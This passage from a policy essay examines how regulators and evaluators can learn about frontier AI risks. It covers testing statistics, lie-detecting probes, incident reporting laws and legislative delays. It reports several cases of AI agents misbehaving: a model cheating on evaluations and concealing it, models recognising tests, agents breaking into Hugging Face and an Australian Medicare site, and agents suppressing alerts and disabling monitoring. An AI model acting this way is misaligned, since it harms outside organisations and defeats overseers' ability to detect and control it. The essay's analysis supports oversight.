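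CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describe these agreements, which vary considerably.

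| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator can examine | What it is assessing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, at roughly the level of Anthropic's own risk teams | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| METR at OpenAI | Whatever the two organisations agree | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, records of interventions and flagged behaviour | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it |
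| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training runs | Debugging and alignment |

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics thought the agreements fell short of it. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Even so, the assessors can address questions that black-box testing cannot. For example, Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will examine the claim that training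 did not reward models for subversion. Checking this claim requires training data and records.

Developers object that wider access could expose trade secrets and weights, and there is some risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Casper and colleagues think developers can reduce the danger by letting auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms on site. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. They also note that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to carry secrets to a competitor, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

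### How much a clean result proves

Even an inspector with unlimited queries can draw only a limited conclusion from a test without failures. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each use. The chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that chance is below 5%, an inspector who sees no failures can rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The largest *p* the inspector cannot rule out solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For large *n*, it is very close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

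Ten thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model used a billion times would fail about 300,000 times. The true rate might be much lower, or even zero, but ten thousand tests cannot establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion clean tests, which would cost $30 billion at $10 each.

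Whether 300,000 failures matter depends on how serious each one is. Slightly wrong recipes would do little harm, but if the failures are break-ins, the clean test result was almost worthless as evidence of safety.

As in a drug trial, the bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. One use in a thousand might combine an impossible task with a poorly secured network, and the model might break into the network in half of those cases. Ten thousand tests drawn at random from real use would include about ten such cases, and the chance of seeing no break-in would be less than 1%. But if the testers never thought of that combination, the model could pass all ten thousand tests and still break in about 500,000 times in a billion uses, well above the supposed maximum of 300,000. Testers cannot fix this by running more tests of the same kind.

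The tests must also be independent. A tester might write 100 scenarios and produce 100 slightly reworded versions of each, making 10,000 tests. If the model always passes or fails all versions of a scenario together, the tester has only 100 independent results, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.03%.

Many safety testers deliberately search for failures instead of sampling typical use. This usually uncovers more failures, especially with white-box access, but the 3/*n* bound no longer applies because nobody knows how the tested inputs relate to those the model will later receive. If a skilled team searches for a month and finds nothing, that is reassuring, but the result cannot be converted into a failure rate.

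### Disputed scores and faulty benchmarks

Testers can have trouble telling success from failure, which the argument so far has assumed they can do. METR (2026) had this trouble in June, when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It does not measure how long the model can keep running.

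GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software for running agents. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Marking cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours).

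The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. A regulator with a legal limit set at a time horizon of, say, 40 hours could not have determined from METR's measurement whether the model had crossed it.

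The benchmark may also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, on which developers long competed, is a set of 500 programming problems that uses automatic tests to check models' solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

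Faulty tests make a model look less able than it is, and having seen the answers makes it look more able, so an official who knew only the final score would not know which way to correct it. Testers can repair a benchmark once someone has found its errors, but a rule that refers to a particular benchmark needs a way to replace that benchmark.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a 2025 experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning showed such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. The true share may have been higher, since these figures include only awareness that appeared in writing. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness made models less likely to act covertly.

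How much recognition weakens a set of tests depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognised a random fifth of 10,000 tests, and the testers knew which, they could discard those 2,000 and keep 8,000 clean results, and the bound would rise only from 3 to 3.75 in 10,000. But a model may be most likely to recognise the tests that matter most, because a staged opportunity to do something dangerous tends to look staged. The remaining tests would then mostly concern harmless situations.

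Many evaluators try to detect the problem by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that this reasoning can help evaluators distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. However, it is not a complete record of what produced the answer. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models' explanations of their decisions did not match their actual reasoning. The written reasoning also becomes less reliable if developers train models to make it look acceptable, which is why METR praised OpenAI for refraining from such training.

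METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, whose faults included cheating and concealing misbehaviour. These faults were fairly overt, and OpenAI had found and reported some of them, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more serious misalignment. METR might worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, traditional tests before release could not settle the matter, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

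About two weeks after METR published this assessment, agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased prototype attacked Hugging Face, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. METR's judgement mainly concerned the model's abilities and OpenAI's monitoring of ordinary internal use, so the attack doesn't refute it. But the attack shows that a regulator could safely infer little from a developer having caught earlier misbehaviour.

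### What interpretability can certify

A model's behaviour in tests may be misleading. Interpretability researchers study the model's internal workings instead, hoping to supply evidence that does not depend on the model behaving in tests as it would in ordinary use.

Evidence from a model's internal activity could in principle be stronger than any number of tests. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can look for flattery and fail to find it, while a white-box inspector can check whether the user's politics can be read from the model's internal activity. If the model has no internal trace of the user's politics, it cannot adjust its answers to match them. But it is hard to establish that there is no trace, because the inspector's method may have missed it.

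Interpretability has had some success at finding hidden properties of models. Goyal and colleagues describe an "auditing game" in which teams of auditors tried to identify a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team with only black-box access did not. The result supports giving auditors more access, though the training data may have helped as much as the weights.

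A lie detector for AI models would be one of the most valuable tools a regulator could have. Goyal and colleagues tried to build such detectors, called probes, for four openly available language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion weights. The models answered true-or-false questions either honestly or, when instructed, dishonestly, and the probes had to identify the lies. Each probe's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

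Access to the models' internals improved the probes' scores a great deal. Probes given 3,000 examples but only text and word probabilities scored 0.90 on average. Those also given a single internal layer scored 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Additional layers made little difference, except with one of the four models.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and as many examples as possible, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where a model changed its usual answer under pressure from a user with harmful intentions, the probes for two of the models performed close to chance. More training examples sometimes made the results worse, probably because the probes were learning features of one kind of lie rather than of lying in general.

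Better methods may well exist, and Goyal and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. But a certificate of honesty would have to cover lies that nobody has thought to collect, and the probes failed on such lies. Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms if lies were rare. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, a detector that caught 95% of lies and wrongly flagged 5% of honest replies would raise more than 50 false alarms for every lie it caught. That rate is acceptable if a person can check each alarm, but not if an official wants to revoke a licence based on a single one.

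In 2026, an inspector can use interpretability to find some hidden objectives, detect known kinds of deception, and decide where to test further. Nobody can yet use it to certify that a frontier model has no dangerous objective or will not deceive people in an unfamiliar situation. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may yield better evidence because its researchers can watch a model change during training, but Mowshowitz reports that the work's main purpose is to monitor and debug training runs, a more modest aim than certification.

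### Acting on partial evidence

Other officials besides drug regulators act on incomplete evidence, and some have faced products that behaved differently under test. In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of diesel cars on ordinary roads. Without reading the cars' software, they found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, though the model had passed its official laboratory test. Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognise the test, and admitted the deception in 2015 after American officials pressed it for an explanation.

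This is a strong argument for testing AI systems in realistic conditions and for letting outsiders do it. But the cars exceeded the limit on almost every drive, so a few drives were enough to reveal the problem. An AI agent that breaks into a server once in 100,000 tasks would probably not do so in a trial that small.

Tests are much better at proving danger than at proving safety. If a model breaks into a protected system in one fair test, the inspector knows that it can and sometimes will do so, even if the next 10,000 tests find no problem. An agency could use that result to delay a release or order a repair without first estimating how often the failure would happen.

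Outside evaluators have already found flaws in AI companies' safeguards and risk assessments. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents, and METR reported in October 2026 that they had discovered several new vulnerabilities. Access to documents can be just as useful, because it lets evaluators identify weak arguments. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research, using some non-public material, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the company had relied on a survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse.

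When testers find nothing wrong with a model, whether it can be released depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, developers can release dangerous models that testers failed to catch. If the developer must make a convincing safety case, the release of safe models may be delayed for years.

Repairing a known failure can also make later tests less informative. A developer may train the model on the examples that exposed the problem, which Casper and colleagues warn can leave the underlying cause in place. If an inspector then repeats the same tests, the model passes because it was trained on them. The inspector needs new tests that the developer has not seen, and a way to judge whether they are equally difficult.

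*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes making developers stake money on their own compliance. A developer pays a fee to enter the market, and a licence then limits its earnings according to how its model performs on test data. The regulator sets the terms so that a developer whose model breaks the rules can expect to earn less than the fee, while one whose model complies can expect a profit. A developer that knows its model breaks the rules therefore has a reason to stay out of the market. The regulator needs only black-box access to the model.

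Singh and colleagues prove that this works only for rules under which any random mixture of two illegal models is also illegal. Many sensible rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a law requires at least 80% accuracy for each of two groups of people. One model scores 99% for the first group and 65% for the second, and another scores the reverse. Both are illegal, but a service that chose between them at random would score 82% for each group and pass. The regulator could tighten the rule to exclude such mixtures, but that would also exclude some honest developers.

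The scheme would suit lending or hiring better than frontier AI. Its basic version assumes that developers know how their models will perform, but they often do not know this for rare, dangerous behaviour, so a developer may sincerely expect to pass and still fail.

Regulators can also keep collecting evidence after release, as they do with medicines. Real use solves the problem of unrealistic tests and provides far more trials. If people used a model 100 million times and reliable monitoring found no break-ins, the 3/*n* bound would fall to 3 in 100 million, provided that later use resembled the use already observed. This may be the best evidence available for frequent, limited harms, but it helps little if the first failure could be catastrophic. It also depends on somebody noticing each failure and recording it in logs that the developer usually holds.

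## What developers know and regulators do not

Officials can't test a model or ask for its logs until they know it exists. They then need to learn what it can do, how the company uses it and what has gone wrong. Each answer helps them decide what to ask next. For example, an official who doesn't know that a company's agents have internet access will not ask what the agents did online.

When a company sells a model, much of what the developer knows about it comes out without any legal duty to disclose it, because customers complain, researchers test the model and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, produces no such signals. It can also be riskier, because companies often give their own staff "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request,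 and may let a model change code or start training runs. A model can gradually go from experiment to everyday tool, with no clear deployment date.

The result is an information asymmetry: the developer knows things about its systems that the regulator, court or victim does not.

### The coverage circle

An agency normally establishes that the law covers a company before demanding information from it. Kwon and Casper found that this sequence fails for internal models. Whether the law covers a company depends on facts such as how much computing power it used in training, and the agency may have no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

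The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. But if a little-known company trained such a system and used it only for its own research, the department would not know whom to ask. The bill also bans deploying a system without complying, but that ban would not apply here because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to somebody outside the company. The company could break the law for years unless an employee spoke up or it released the model.

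A duty to register gives regulators some of the information they would otherwise lack. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew it every two years. California's SB 53 has many nearly identical provisions but no registration requirement.

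| Law | How officials learn whom it covers | What they receive about models used only internally |
|---|---|---|
| Federal bill of 2025 | They have to find out for themselves | Code, data and weights, if they know to ask |
| California's SB 53 | They have to find out for themselves | A confidential summary of catastrophic risks every quarter |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers register | A confidential summary of catastrophic risks every quarter |
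| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers notify the Commission when a model reaches the compute threshold | Mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures |

The circle matters more for obscure companies and individual models than for the best-known laboratories, since officials already know that OpenAI, for example, trains frontier models. Even in New York, the register will identify developers but not the models they use internally.

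Officials also have little way to check the quarterly summaries, because neither state's law requires developers to attach the underlying test data or sets up independent verification. Both laws require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines that word. The company also decides when it has changed a model enough to owe a new disclosure. If it retrains the model slightly every day in February and treats each change as minor, the model may be much more capable by March without the company having to file a new disclosure.

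Regulators could get some information from somebody other than the developer. American tax officials estimate that people misreport about 1% of their wages, which employers also report to the government, but about 55% of income that hardly anyone else reports. Data-centre operators could similarly tell officials about very large training runs. This would work less well for developers that run their own data centres, and it would reveal that a model existed but not what it could do.

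### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is older than the frontier AI laws and shows what can happen when companies judge for themselves whether a law applies. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and gender bias every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. The employer must post a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

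For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and recorded what a job applicant would find. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers have a good deal of discretion in deciding whether theirs do. An employer that posted nothing might have had no such tool, decided that its tool was exempt, or ignored the law. If 5% of the employers used covered tools, about 20 should have posted audits, and 18 would be nearly full compliance. If half of them did, about 196 should have posted audits, and compliance would be around 9%. The investigators could not tell which was closer to the truth, because both cases look the same from outside the companies.

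Officials with more access might have done better, but the city apparently did not try very hard. The State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the department flagged one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. The department could therefore have found more with more effort, and it has promised to be more proactive.

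Applicants were a poor substitute for an agency. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, by a partner in the study, concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the notices and audits. People harmed by a frontier model's mistake may be even worse placed, since they may never have dealt with its developer.

Frontier developers are also the first to decide whether an incident is reportable. If California receives no incident reports from a developer in a given year, officials cannot tell whether there were no incidents, the developer failed to notice them, or it decided that they did not meet the definition of a reportable incident.

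### California's questions to OpenAI

Prosecutors can sometimes get around the coverage circle by using laws that apply to every business. At the end of September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information that officials can make before any lawsuit. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes an inquiry that went beyond the Hugging Face attack to other cybersecurity incidents and risks. OpenAI responded that it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

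Seven weeks later the state sued, accusing OpenAI of stonewalling. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It had allegedly produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. According to the complaint, OpenAI did admit losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* notes that this was more incidents than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

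In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman describes an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including detailed technical and independent reports, and promises to keep sharing information with Bonta's office. The reply does not discuss what OpenAI handed over. No court has ruled on the dispute. Some redactions may have had good reasons, such as hiding an unfixed security flaw, but outsiders cannot judge that without seeing the documents.

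The count of 80 is hard to interpret because a loss of control might be one agent opening a forbidden web page or hundreds of agents attacking a company. OpenAI told Australian officials that its review of past activity covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Eighty incidents would be a tiny fraction of these, assuming OpenAI found them all, but that would not be reassuring if one of them was the attack on Hugging Face. To assess the danger, the state would need to know how serious each incident was, whether the incidents had common causes and how long staff took to notice. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the attorney general's office's claim that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

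The investigation was still useful, because the public would not otherwise have known that the number was so high. The state can also demand documents in its lawsuit, and a judge can settle any disagreements.

Even a prosecutor with a subpoena has to know roughly what to ask for. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a subpoena that defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" by referring to blog posts by OpenAI and Hugging Face. The definition also included any other unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents that month, in case the posts had left something out. Even this broader definition missed a break-in at an Australian government website on 18 June, which OpenAI had already documented internally and the Australian government did not yet know about.

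### Eighty-four days in Australia

In the Australian case, OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's timeline, which relies on documents tabled in parliament, the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor".

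OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, about 55 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later. On OpenAI's account, neither the company nor the government knew about the break-in for most of the 84 days before that email. Only the last 29 days are clearly a case of the developer knowing something that the government did not.

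Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account. The company accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Marles said Sam Altman did not mention the matter when they met earlier in September.

Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, counted from discovery, Australia would have received the news by about 15 August. That would have been a real improvement, but the website flaw would still have been open for eight weeks.

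The government then caused further delay. OpenAI had emailed an address where the public reports security flaws, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the break-in until 19 September. Government systems had also failed to detect the intrusion in June, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised to investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

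Australian law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they could currently choose whether to report such incidents and would welcome a mandatory system, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that they include a deadline for reporting harm caused by AI and some protection from penalties for companies that report on time. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

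### When the developer does not know either

A disclosure law can reveal only what the developer has noticed. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after it had ended, whether Hugging Face told it, as California alleges in its complaint, or it worked this out from its own alert. Even if OpenAI had fully complied with a duty to report attacks, its report would have come too late to stop this one.

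OpenAI's staff did know about the earlier warnings. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. If they had been required to report near misses within 72 hours, an official would have received the report by 8 July, three days before the attack began. Under California's usual 15-day deadline, it could have arrived as late as 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even with the earlier report, an official might not have stopped the tests, since OpenAI's staff thought they had made the necessary repairs.

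A developer that does not know what its agents are doing needs to monitor them better, and a law can require that too. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Other companies may have similar weaknesses. METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Relying on AI monitors may be unavoidable when there are far too many transcripts for people to read, but agents can interfere with their monitors. According to the Associated Press' account of the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn monitoring off.

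Kwon and Casper suggest requiring companies to keep auditable records of incidents, test results and changes to internal systems. An inspector could check that the records exist and that AI agents cannot alter them. She could also plant a harmless violation and time how long the company takes to notice it. If the company failed this test, a lack of incident reports from it would be weak evidence that no incidents had occurred.

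### What counts as an incident

The EU AI Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Under Article 55, they must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a reporting template and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

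The gaps are mostly in the definitions. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The Medicare break-in led to none of these, as far as anyone knows. Neither did many of the events that would have warned OpenAI about its sandbox. *AI Act incident notification* adds that the definition fits general-purpose models poorly because it refers to the failure of an AI system, and a model is only one part of a system.

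The Act's deadlines are also clearer for other products. Article 73, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, gives providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, at most two days to report the gravest incidents. Article 55 gives no number of days. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on reporting that covered high-risk systems and expressly excluded general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice fills some of the gap. Kwon and Casper note that companies that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, even if they never release the model.

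Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore have lost control of its agents 80 times without being required to report any of those incidents to the state.

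A broader definition would bring in more warnings and also more trivial reports. Aviation has faced this problem for decades. Since 1976, American pilots and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. Analysts search the tens of thousands of reports received each year for common hazards. Australia's plan to protect companies that report on time is based on similar reasoning. AI companies might be less willing to report than pilots, since they could lose customers over an embarrassing report, but confidentiality would reduce that fear.

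Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to require developers of general-purpose models to supply documents and information, and to fine those that give false or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, it can arrange its own evaluation of the model. California and New York have no comparable way to check a developer's quarterly summary.

Even so, the Commission has to specify what information it is requesting. Kwon and Casper's objection to powers that depend on a request applies here, because officials who do not know about a particular internal model or near miss are unlikely to ask about it. They can ask broadly, for a list of every model above a certain size or every unauthorised connection to the internet. The company then has to decide what belongs on the list, and officials need some independent way to tell whether anything is missing.

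### Employees and evaluators inside the company

Employees are one such independent source. SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and to update them monthly on the investigation. Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential because insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations in internal systems.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who merely sees an agent doing something alarming may not qualify. California's older whistleblower law protects employees generally when they report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but a dangerous test may break no rule. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's RAISE Act.

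Legal protection also cannot ensure that an employee notices a problem, understands its importance and is willing to risk a career over it. After the Hugging Face attack, fifteen states wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve its records and protect employees from retaliation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In its lawsuit, California accuses the company of discouraging staff from speaking up about safety. If so, some of the most useful information may have stayed inside the company even though employees wanted to share it.

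An incident report describes a failure, but embedded evaluators, such as the METR staff now working inside Anthropic, can also learn from daily contact which models a company uses, what permissions those models have and how staff respond to an ordinary alert. This helps them recognise when something is unusual. They can also notice when a company has stopped reporting a kind of incident that still happens.

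But the current arrangements are voluntary, and these evaluators are not government officials. A company that dislikes their conclusions can decline to renew the agreement. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where American government inspectors work at the plants and see monitoring data as it comes in. A law could similarly allow companies to train the largest models only if they give evaluators access, and require the evaluators to report certain findings directly to an agency.

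Even official inspectors can miss a great deal. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives traded in London while dozens of federal examiners were working inside the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left important figures out of its regular reports and that examiners had failed to follow up on warning signs in the reports they did receive. AI evaluators could likewise be denied important information or fail to pursue warning signs, and they would also be tempted to be lenient with people they work beside and may want to work for.

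### The staff to use what they receive

An agency with better access still needs staff who understand what they see, and AI companies compete to hire the same people. In 2025 the highest salary on the US government's general pay scale was $195,200. That June, Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers went to very few people, but companies can outbid an agency with much smaller ones.

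Some governments have given their experts little money or power. Australia set up its AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Its job was to monitor harms and advise other regulators. METR's study of the Hugging Face attack alone used about US$400,000 of computing credits. An institute with that budget could afford an occasional study like this, but hardly one for each of 80 losses of control.

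Governments can narrow this gap by hiring people who have worked for developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind by offering higher pay than most of the civil service and the chance to work on models before release. Agencies can also hire outside evaluators or charge developers for inspections, as nuclear regulators do.

Not every useful job requires a leading AI researcher. Services Australia's first problem was that its staff checked an inbox once a day and had no procedure for handling a message about an AI agent. An official who read OpenAI's email on the morning it arrived and knew whom to call could have saved several days. The government's new national standards, due by the end of 2026, are supposed to set out how companies should notify it.

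## How slowly rules are made and how easily they are undone

Australia plans to introduce its incident-reporting law in 2027. Parliament will then have to debate it and companies will probably get time to prepare, so the first mandatory report could arrive two years after the Medicare break-in. Delays like this are part of the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, an American law professor who edited a book on the subject in 2011, gave two causes. Legislators tend to write laws for the technology of the time, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could revise those laws have become slower.

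Governments cannot solve the problem of slow rulemaking just by acting earlier. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Once the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Early in the twentieth century, for example, a British royal commission on the motor car thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood the effects of exhaust fumes and congestion, they had built their towns around cars.

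Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse. For AI, this favours keeping a model's weights on the developer's servers, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model overnight but cannot recall weights it has published.

### Legislative timetables

Some legislatures have been much quicker than others.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | First duties | First enforcement powers |
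|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2026, postponed to December 2027 | Same as first duties |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | April 2024 | May 2024 | February 2026, postponed to June 2026, then repealed | Never |
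| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | None | None |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | November 2026 (registration) | January 2027 |

Illinois adopted its own frontier AI law, SB 315, in 2026.

The EU took 37 months to adopt its AI Act, including a late rewrite after ChatGPT appeared, and more than five years to gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

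The high-risk rules cover AI used in areas such as hiring and credit. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act. The new dates became law on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. Duties for AI built into products the EU already regulates, such as machinery, were delayed until August 2028. The EU delayed the rules partly because private standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) points out that governments rely on these bodies because legislators and officials lack the technical knowledge to write the standards themselves.

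American states moved faster. California's SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature, but it was the state's second attempt. The first, SB 1047, was introduced nearly two years before the first duties under SB 53 took effect.

AI models change faster still. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the most capable model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader lasted about seven weeks. At that rate, about five models would hold the lead in the time California took to pass SB 53.

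A new leading AI system may be only slightly better than the last, so the growth of abilities over time is a better guide. METR found that the length of task AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates are nearer four months. If legislators start work when the best agent can manage a one-hour task, and their law takes effect 24 months later, a four-month doubling time allows six doublings. The best agent can then manage a 64-hour task, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work. With a seven-month doubling time, it can manage a task of about 11 hours.

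During a nine-month process, the length of time an agent can work would grow only about 4.8-fold or 2.4-fold, so a quick legislature can avoid much of the problem. The trend may also slow, and an agent that can work 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous.

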